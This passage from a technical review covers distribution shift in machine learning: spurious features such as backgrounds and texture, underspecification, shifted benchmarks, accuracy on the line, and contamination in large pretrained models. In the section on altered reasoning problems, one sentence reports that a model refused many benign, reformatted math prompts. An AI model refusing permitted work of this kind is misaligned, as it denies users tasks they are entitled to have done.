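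Models rely on unstable features partly because training adjusts a network in proportion to its remaining errors. Once an easy feature gets most examples right, those examples do little to make the network learn other features. Arjovsky and colleagues add that training methods for very large networks tend to pick the simplest of the many solutions that fit the data, and that a spurious cue is often simpler than the real one.

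### Birds, colored digits and elephant skin

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) turned the bird example into a dataset, Waterbirds, to test group-robust training, which minimizes the worst group's error instead of the average error. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Of the 4,795 training images, 95% had a matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 images. In the test set, each type of bird was split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

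They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. With ordinary training, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighting each group by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. This is consistent with the network mostly using the background and memorizing the exceptions, which is easy with only about 240 of them.

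After one pass through the training data, accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, which suggests that the network learned the background first. The background may not fully explain the low accuracy, since about three quarters of the training images were landbirds and an early bias toward the more common class would have the same effect.

Kirichenko and colleagues provided more direct causal evidence by varying how strongly bird type was correlated with background. They tested each network on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

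| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Strengthening the link lowered accuracy on the usual images by more than 50 points but hardly changed it on grey ones. All three networks could recognize the birds, but they differed in how much a misleading background affected their predictions. A fourth network, trained only on birds against grey, scored 95.5% on grey images but 75.2% on the worst group of the usual ones. It saw no scenery in this training, so it could not have learned a spurious correlation between background and bird there. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently lower accuracy about as much as a misleading correlation can.

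Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST so that even a perfect learner would rely on an unstable feature, color. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green so that color matched the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. In the pooled training data, color is right 85% of the time. When color and shape disagree, color is more likely to be right, so the best possible classifier for the training data ignores the digit's shape.

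A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data but 17.1% on the test data, while a network given only greyscale images scored about 73% on both. More data of the same kind would not have helped the first network, because its accuracy was already close to the best possible on the source distribution.

The two training sets do contain evidence that color is unstable, because its accuracy differs between them (80% and 90%) while the accuracy of shape does not. Invariant risk minimization, the training method that Colored MNIST was built to test, looks for such differences, which pooling the data hides. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same criticism of MNIST itself, whose makers mixed two groups of writers and so discarded the evidence of which features were stable across the groups.

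Both of these experiments planted a spurious feature, but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, looked for one that networks had learned from ordinary photographs. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other networks, the figure was between 17% and 43%.

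To find the cause, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's outline but made its texture useless for prediction. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so the architecture can use shape but has little need to on ordinary ImageNet. A network limited to patches 9 pixels wide had the right class in its top five guesses for 70% of the original photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

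*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion. In the mixed images, the texture often covered the background as well as the object, and it also carried color and fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. Instead of mixing cues, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small contours. After the same shuffling, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

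That comparison is not quite even, though, because by the paper's measures the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The older network may therefore depend on texture more than the 80% suggests. In both studies, that network used local detail where people use the whole object, and a different training procedure reduced this reliance on local detail.

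### Models that tie on the ordinary test

In Colored MNIST, high accuracy on the source conflicts with high accuracy on the target. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and contrasts it with underspecification, where many different models do equally well on the source and the training procedure does not favor those that would also do well elsewhere. Retraining with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, helps to tell the two apart. A structural failure recurs every time, whereas an underspecified model behaves differently between runs.

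"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of ResNet-50 that were trained identically except for the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to its rank on the pixelated one, so a developer could not have used ordinary scores to pick the copies that were more robust to pixelation.

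Chance explains only a small part of the lost accuracy here. All 50 copies lost more than about 45 points, and changing the seed shifted the result by only a few points either way. In other tests, accuracy varied little between copies. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but any two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore fail on quite different inputs.

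The study found the same pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions, again differing only in their random starting point, performed almost identically on the four types of camera in the training data but varied more on a fifth type. Two of them had nearly the same calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on the first four types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but a statistical test indicated that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

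### Learned but underweighted

The near-constant scores on grey backgrounds suggest that networks learn to recognize birds even when they rely on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues used this finding to correct that reliance. An image classifier has many layers that turn the picture into a list of features, and a last layer that computes a weighted sum of those features. They kept the feature layers unchanged and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from every group, so that the background no longer predicted the bird.

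On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The starting worst-group accuracy is higher than the 60.0% in the original study because the training settings differed. On a set of celebrity portraits where gender is a spurious feature for hair color, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller for text. On the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" are the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

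A new last layer can only reweight features that already exist, so the stable feature must have been present in the network, and ordinary training had given it too little weight. A model's choices may therefore be a poor measure of what it has learned. Retraining only the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on repainted images raised its preference for shape from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%, so the weights of the last layer were only part of the problem.

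Retraining the last layer has limits. In the test with digits and vehicles, it could recover the vehicle almost fully if the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of training images, but not if it matched in all of them. Networks seem to learn a hard feature well only when the training data include a few exceptions, although easier features, such as the difference between a coat and a dress, could be recovered even after training with a perfect correlation. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical images and found that it can improve results for the worst group but still leave the model susceptible to spurious features. Someone must also know what the spurious feature is to collect data in which it is balanced.

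### A world with known probabilities

With real photographs, nobody knows the true probability of a label given an image. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, avoided this problem by generating images of cats, dogs and wild animals with a normalizing flow, a generative model that assigns an exact probability to each image. The best possible accuracy on these images was 99.77%. They applied each shift to the training images and tested every network on the same clean, balanced set, whereas usually the training data are clean and the data encountered in use are not.

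| Change to the training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 97.7% |
| Classes in the ratio 70 : 20 : 10 | 97.4% |
| Moderate noise | 95.7% |
| Strong noise | 76.9% |

Class frequencies made little difference because nearly every image clearly showed which animal it was. When the most common class becomes seven times as frequent as the rarest, a well-fitted model shifts its odds between them by a factor of seven, which changes its answer only when the image is fairly ambiguous. The medical test in the earlier example gave much weaker evidence, so a change in prevalence greatly reduced its precision. The result therefore does not show that label shift can be ignored in general.

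Strong noise did more harm, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points over only three runs. The networks scored 98% on held-out images with the same noise, so testing on those images did not reveal the problem.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the kind of shift matters more than its size, because noise and imbalance had different effects at a comparable KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). According to their appendix, however, they computed the divergence from class frequencies alone, so it is close to zero for noise of any strength. The experiment therefore never compares shifts of equal size, which undercuts their conclusion.

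### Altered reasoning problems

Outsiders seldom know a large language model's training distribution, so they cannot vary it. Instead, they change something in the test that should not affect the answer. In GSM-Symbolic, an influential test of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 grade-school math problems from a public benchmark and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

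Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. Their analysis accounted for the fact that the 50 versions of each problem are not independent, and it found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which was enough to explain the change in four of those eight. Small changes in the other 12 may have gone undetected because the test had only 100 original problems. Still, the evidence for a general failure is much weaker than it first looked.

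Newer models lose little accuracy when only names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, measured a drop of 1.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on 1,000 of these problems. Even this drop may not necessarily come from a spurious feature, because the original problems are public and may have been in the model's training data.

Irrelevant information did more harm. In an example from the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. Some models got this right but failed when the problem also mentioned the age of Claire's father. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that adding one such clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. A plausible but unproven explanation is that models learn to use every number, which would work well in training, since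 school problems rarely include a number the solution doesn't need, but fail here. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that tests of this sort show that a model fails but don't locate the fault inside it.

Language and problem structure still matter for models with downloadable weights. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of altered math problems in Bangla, the best models scored above 85% when only the numbers changed, but most stayed below 80% when the problem gained an extra step or its whole numbers became decimals or fractions. An extra step makes a problem harder for anyone, so only part of that gap can reflect unfamiliarity.

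In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they spelled each word backwards or alternated the words of two problems. Every prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models of early 2026, lost little accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score but doesn't show that it couldn't solve them. For some of the five models with downloadable weights, accuracy fell by as much as 54% on average and 100% on particular alterations. Responses that ran out of space counted as wrong, so part of this loss may come from how much text it took to undo the changes rather than from faulty reasoning.

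In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues varied only the length of the task, asking models to solve several unaltered problems in a row and scoring just the last one. All the downloadable models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models were more resilient. Long tasks and heavily scrambled text therefore remain difficult mainly for downloadable models. Changing names and numbers, which started the debate, now reduces good models' accuracy very little.

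### From cause to frequency

Kirichenko and colleagues changed only the share of matching backgrounds, so they could attribute the fall from 92% to 38% to that share. But the size of the fall depends on the share, which the experimenter chooses. To predict the harm in an application, one would have to know how many spurious features its data contain, how strongly each one predicts the output, and whether it will still do so in use.

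Ordinary datasets contain unstable features. Kirichenko and colleagues cite findings that most ImageNet photographs of butterflies also show flowers, and that most of those labelled "tench", a kind of fish, show an angler holding it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. Chest X-ray models have also relied on hospital markers. Researchers found these cases because they suspected a particular feature or noticed a failure, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

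Arjovsky and colleagues argue that ordinary training has a good chance of working when people labeled the images by looking at them, because the relation between image and label should then stay much the same from place to place. If the label comes from elsewhere, as when a biopsy determines whether an X-ray shows a tumor, the relation can change with the hospital or the patients. Even when people label images by eye, a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird, as the networks trained on Waterbirds did.

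## Benchmarks that measure accuracy on shifted data

Benchmarks are closer to real applications than experiments with planted features. They score many models on the same two test sets, one from the source distribution and one from a different distribution. Researchers have mainly built the second set by repeating the original data collection, altering the original images, or holding out whole domains, such as a hospital.

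### Collecting ImageNet again

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make a new test set as similar as possible to the original ImageNet test set. They searched the same website, Flickr, for photographs from about the same years. Online workers checked the labels under the original instructions, and the team sampled 10,000 of the images that passed. Models from a decade of research were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on this new test set, ImageNetV2, than on the original.

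| Model | Original test images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (the best on the original images) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Chance can't explain these drops, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The results also count against overfitting to the test set. Developers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet images for almost ten years. If overfitting had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than AlexNet did. Each additional point of accuracy on the original images came with about 1.1 more points on the new ones.

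The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions, which the team had worked hard to avoid. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. A slightly different image filter could therefore lower a model's accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years. As with the students' handwriting, part of the drop comes from harder examples rather than unfamiliar ones.

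The same exercise on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, found accuracy drops of 3 to 15 percentage points. The best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

These results are from 2019, but the ImageNet gap has lasted. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning methods in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, and the best method scored 75.1% on the original images and 63.9% on ImageNetV2. They started from a small model that they had deliberately weakened, so larger models will score higher on both. Still, the 11-point gap is about what a model with that accuracy would have shown in 2019.

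### Adding noise, blur and fog

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by digitally altering the ImageNet validation images. It applies 15 corruptions, including random noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles changes it has not seen.

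Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet. For one corruption, it is

(sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

The average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, times 100, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019, meaning that it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it was wrong 77% of the time. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted ones. The ratio was 57% for changes in brightness and 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass.

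Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version that first subtracts each model's error on clean images, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. For example, if AlexNet's average error on corrupted images were 80%, ResNet-50's would be about 61%. From clean to corrupted images, AlexNet's error would rise by 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by about 37.5. ResNet-50 would do better on corrupted images only because its error on clean images is lower to begin with.

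Corruptions still reduce the accuracy of some much newer networks. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) froze a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of several datasets, including corrupted ones. With the usual choice of features, taken from whichever layer worked best, accuracy was 92% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 78% with altered contrast and 58% with Gaussian noise. This test differs from ImageNet-C because the classifier was trained on corrupted images, although the network beneath it was not. The drop in accuracy suggests that the frozen features had lost much of the information needed to classify the images, or at least held it in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

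### Holding out real domains

WILDS, the best-known benchmark of the third kind, has ten datasets from real applications. In one of them, iWildCam, models identify the animal in a camera-trap photograph and are tested on cameras that supplied no training images. In FMoW, models identify what a satellite image shows. They train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and each model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In Camelyon17, models predict whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor. The test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently.

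Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that Camelyon17 models with 95% accuracy on new tissue from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue from a hospital not seen in training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews such benchmarks and describes the gaps on WILDS as substantial, even for methods that do very well on synthetic shifts.

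A drop in accuracy on a held-out domain can still come from both the shift itself and harder data, since the new hospital's slides may be harder to read. NIST separated these two causes for handwriting by also training a classifier on the students' digits. This comparison isn't possible on a benchmark without a model trained on the held-out domain.

### Accuracy on the line

On most of the benchmarks that Miller and colleagues examined, models with equal source accuracy also had similar target accuracy. The 2010 bound on target error allows large differences between such models, and these do occur on Camelyon17. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to transformers, and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. On many pairs of test sets, the points fell close to a single rising line, a pattern now called accuracy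 on the line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models scored on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for 162 models on FMoW, but only 54% for camera-trap models trained from scratch.

Training a model for longer, giving it more data from the same source or changing its settings kept it on the line relating ordinary held-out accuracy to accuracy on the target data. A developer facing such a shift can therefore rank models by ordinary held-out accuracy, and can predict a new model's accuracy on the target data if someone has already fitted the line.

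The line is straight only on transformed axes. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 84%, which is reasonable because a model near 100% has few errors left to remove.

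On ImageNetV2, a straight line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 predicts 21.4% accuracy for the Fisher vectors on ordinary axes and 25.1% on probit axes. The true figure is 24.1%, so the probit prediction is closer. For PNASNet, at the high end of the accuracy range, the probit line predicts 72.6% and the true figure is 72.2%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. In it, the examples of each of two classes form a round, bell-shaped cloud, and a classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the clouds. The probit of its accuracy is then the distance from a cloud's center to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift multiplies all these distances by a and the spread by b, it multiplies every classifier's probit by a/b, so all the classifiers lie on one line with slope a/b. With a = 0.7 and b = 1, a classifier with 84% accuracy falls to 76%, and one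 with 97.7% falls to 92%. The shift may also move the clouds in a random direction, but this hardly matters when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost certain to be nearly parallel to any given boundary.

Mania and Sra offer another explanation, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. If a weaker model is rarely right on examples that a stronger one gets wrong, and the shift is mild, the stronger model should stay ahead on the shifted data.

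The line can also be used to measure robustness separately from ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test score by a line fitted to models trained only on the standard data. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 28 points on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness is about zero because the line predicts almost all of that lead. Most ways of improving a model raise its accuracy on both test sets without changing its effective robustness.

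### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues suspected that one reason is that patches from the same slide or hospital are similar, so a large test set behaves like a much smaller one. When they imitated this by building a CIFAR-10 test set from many near-copies of a few images, out-of-distribution accuracy became more variable.

The line also fits poorly for some synthetic corruptions. When CIFAR-10 models were tested on images with fog, it fitted almost perfectly, but with Gaussian noise it explained only 44% of the variation. In the cloud model, this may be because ordinary noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Such noise changes every pixel independently, whereas neighboring pixels in real images tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same correlations as the images, the line explained 93%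 of the variation.

In both cases the correlation was weak. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where it was negative. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each many times on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, further passes slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals used in training and lowered it on the new one. They found similar reversals, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

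Earlier studies could easily miss this reversal. It disappears if all ten networks are plotted together using only the models trained for ten passes, and the points form a vertical streak. Teney and colleagues recommend against choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy alone, because on datasets with this reversal, doing so rejects the models that do best on shifted data. On Camelyon17, however, ordinary training produced only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. The trend became obvious only after they added thousands of classifiers trained with a method that pushes them to rely on different features from one another, and few developers would use that method.

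Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that together can reverse the correlation between accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data. The training data must contain wrong labels, the model must fit all of them, and there must be many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. The relevant features point to the right label, so to fit a wrong one, the model has to put weight on nuisance features that happen to single out that example. The effects of these small weights mostly cancel out on new data from the source, but they can add up if the distribution of the nuisance features shifts.

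Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of n nuisance features, and a shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the unfavorable direction. An example's score then falls by about 0.05n. If the score was 1 and any score above 0 is classified correctly, 20 such features bring it down to the boundary on average, and 100 bring it to −4. The random part of the change grows only with the square root of n, so with many features nearly every example ends up on the wrong side. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of labeling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with a linear classifier, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

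Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which they had linked the type of object to the region of the world. When half of the labels were subject to noise and the networks fitted every training image, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse out of distribution. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the networks did not fit them all. Most datasets have far less label noise than this, and on Colored MNIST the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. The result therefore shows how the correlation can become negative, but gives little indication of how often it does.

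### What an average can hide

A correlation can be positive over a whole test set but negative over most of it. Suppose a weaker model has 70% accuracy on three quarters of the images and 60% on the rest, while a better model has 68% and 90%. The better model's overall accuracy is 73.5%, against 67.5% for the weaker model, even though it is less accurate on three quarters of the images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets of this kind. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with in-distribution accuracy.

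Their most striking case is a chest X-ray task, in which models are trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60. For the other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below made up about 47% of a set of online comments, 27% and 41% of the tissue from two Camelyon17 hospitals, 25% of the photographs from a camera trap, and 6% of a set of sketches.

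A search through so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models that weren't used in the search. In one check, these models came from different architecture families, and the reversal was weaker but still present. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong, so the selected subsets aren't just collections of hard or mislabeled images.

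It is less clear that spurious features are the cause. Any two models with different errors will each do better on some examples, and the search collects the examples where the models with lower in-distribution accuracy do better. In the X-ray data, the selected patients more often had certain pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs), which at least suggests a medical pattern. For the ordinary photographs, automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were unreliable. A hospital also couldn't use the method to find the affected patients in advance, because the search requires the correct labels.

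In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This claim is stronger than the correlations support. With a correlation of −0.3, the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy tends to do somewhat worse than others on the subset, but it may be far from the worst.

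In a related criticism of the choice of datasets, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature becomes misleading in the test data. Most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, which by this argument means that their spurious features do not become misleading enough to reveal such reliance. A network that relied on green pastures to recognize cows would do well on such a benchmark, because most of the test cows would stand in pastures too. This might help explain why ordinary training did as well as specialized methods on the seven datasets of DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built to compare them in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

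Methods that predict a model's accuracy on an unlabeled, shifted dataset also fail when spurious features are strong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods failed when the data's subgroups combined a class with a spurious attribute, but worked much better on subgroups without this combination.

### Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

Most of the models above were trained on one fairly narrow dataset. Today's large models are trained on much of the web, which contains sketches, cartoons, X-rays and photographs taken in fog. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen says researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

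CLIP, a model trained on images from the web and their captions, provided much of the early evidence for this view. It can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task. The user describes each class in words, and CLIP picks the description that best fits the image. Because this doesn't involve training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP has less opportunity to learn cues that work only on ImageNet.

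The version of CLIP that Son and colleagues tested was slightly less accurate than AlexNet on the original ImageNet images (54.2% against 56.5%), but more accurate on ImageNetV2 (48.4% against 44.0%). The table below compares this version with the probit line through AlexNet and ResNet-152. A line through only two models is rough, so differences of about a point mean little. "Forgetting" is an attempt, described below, to remove some of CLIP's knowledge.

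| CLIP model | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2% | 48.4% | 41.8% | +6.6 points |
| Zero-shot, after forgetting | 48.8% | 41.8% | 36.8% | +5.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet, after forgetting | 69.8% | 58.4% | 57.5% | +0.9 points |

Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate on both test sets but removed most of its effective robustness. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for accuracy on ImageNetV2, where it scores almost 17 points higher than before fine-tuning.

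Wider training data do not always help in this sense. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better on both FMoW test sets, but stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies as networks trained from scratch. On the camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line. ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which may help with an unfamiliar camera but wouldn't help much with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

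The main objection is that the "unseen" domains may not be unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warned that pretrained weights can carry information about the test domain into a benchmark. A model trained on millions of drawings faces no shift when tested on drawings. Salaudeen and colleagues faced the same problem when vision-language models showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on their selected subsets, where ordinary models had shown negative ones. They did not count this as robustness, because the models may have trained on these public datasets or, if they had not, both test sets were equally unfamiliar to them.

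Retraining gives the most direct evidence of contamination. Son and colleagues report that Mayilvahanan and co-workers (2024) retrained CLIP on natural photographs only, and that its out-of-distribution accuracy fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone. This suggests that CLIP's advantage on drawings and other renditions came mostly from having such images in its training data.

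In 2025, Son and colleagues tried a test that needed less compute. They made a trained CLIP model forget DomainNet, a collection of images that includes photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. To do this, they trained the model to produce indistinguishable features for DomainNet images and random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images. Its average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, whereas training on the captioned images alone lowered it only to 49.7%. They interpreted the drop as a sign that existing tests overestimate robustness to new domains.

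Two results weaken this evidence. Forgetting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so it damaged more than knowledge of unusual styles. Accuracy also fell by 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but by less than two points on a separate set of ImageNet sketches. If CLIP's skill with sketches depended on what it had forgotten, the second drop should have been larger.

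In the same study, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet helped less on datasets further from ImageNet, and on the furthest ones every method that retrained the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a different trade-off in two newer vision-language models, with 7 billion and 11 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on examples with a greater variety of spurious features made the models more accurate on images with new kinds of spurious features but less accurate on images without any.

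How much contamination matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company whose customers upload drawings benefits from a model trained on drawings, whether or not this counts as generalization. Broad training solves that company's problem by bringing drawings inside the support of the source distribution. But the model's score on drawings then gives little information about its accuracy on inputs that are rare or absent on the web, such as images from a new type of scanner.

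Some benchmarks use test material written so that it cannot be in anybody's training data. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of environments that are new to the model. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

A launch score on ARC-AGI-3 gives little information about later models, and the test can't distinguish between the possible reasons for any later rise. Models might become better at exploring unfamiliar environments in general, or developers might train them on similar tasks once the format is public, which would make the environments less unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 also has no in-distribution counterpart, so nobody can use it to compute a drop in accuracy or effective robustness.

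### Shifts that somebody chose

Every benchmark reflects its designers' guesses about what will change. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in practice, but ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruptions equally because nobody knows those frequencies. A classifier on a delivery robot in a foggy city would need very different weights from one sorting an archive of old JPEG files, and either might encounter a change that ImageNet-C doesn't include.

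Benchmarks built from real domains can also have too few test domains. Camelyon17's standard test uses only one held-out hospital, which is far too few to reveal a failure that affects 5% of hospitals. Benchmarks have also covered a narrow range of shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* cites work on NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, that found this by measuring covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets. The multimodal paper's own benchmark adds cases in which one type of input, such as the sound of a video, is missing.

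Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, question the assumption that accuracy on a different dataset shows how a system will fail in deployment. They check question-answering models' scores on such datasets against shortcuts that earlier work had documented in these models. A dataset can expose a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut happens to fail on it.

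Salaudeen, Chiou and co-authors suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many relations in the data at once. Designers then don't have to specify each change themselves, although researchers still choose which events to study.

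## Backtests: models trained on the past and scored on later data

In a backtest, researchers train a model on data up to one date and score it on later data. The later data contain whatever actually changed, so researchers don't have to guess the changes, as they did when building ImageNet-C. The name comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on historical prices before risking money on it.

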